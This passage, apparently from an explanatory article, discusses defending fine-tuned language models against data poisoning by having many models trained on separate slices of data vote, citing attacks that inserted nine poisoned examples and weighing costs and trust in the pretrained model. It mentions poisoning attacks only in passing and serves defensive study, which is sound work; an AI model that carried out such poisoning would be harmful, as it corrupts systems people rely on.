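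Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues' attacks inserted sets of nine examples, so a vote among 18 or 19 fine-tuned models could in principle rule them out for inputs on which the models agree. All the models could start from the same pretrained model without weakening the proof, because the fine-tuning data did not influence that model. If fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters, storing 50 versions is easy, and training them on separate parts of the data takes about as long as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The developer would still have to run up to 50 versions for each answer and trust that nobody had poisoned the pretrained model. That could be reasonable for a classifier that makes a few important decisions a day, such as whether to block a payment.
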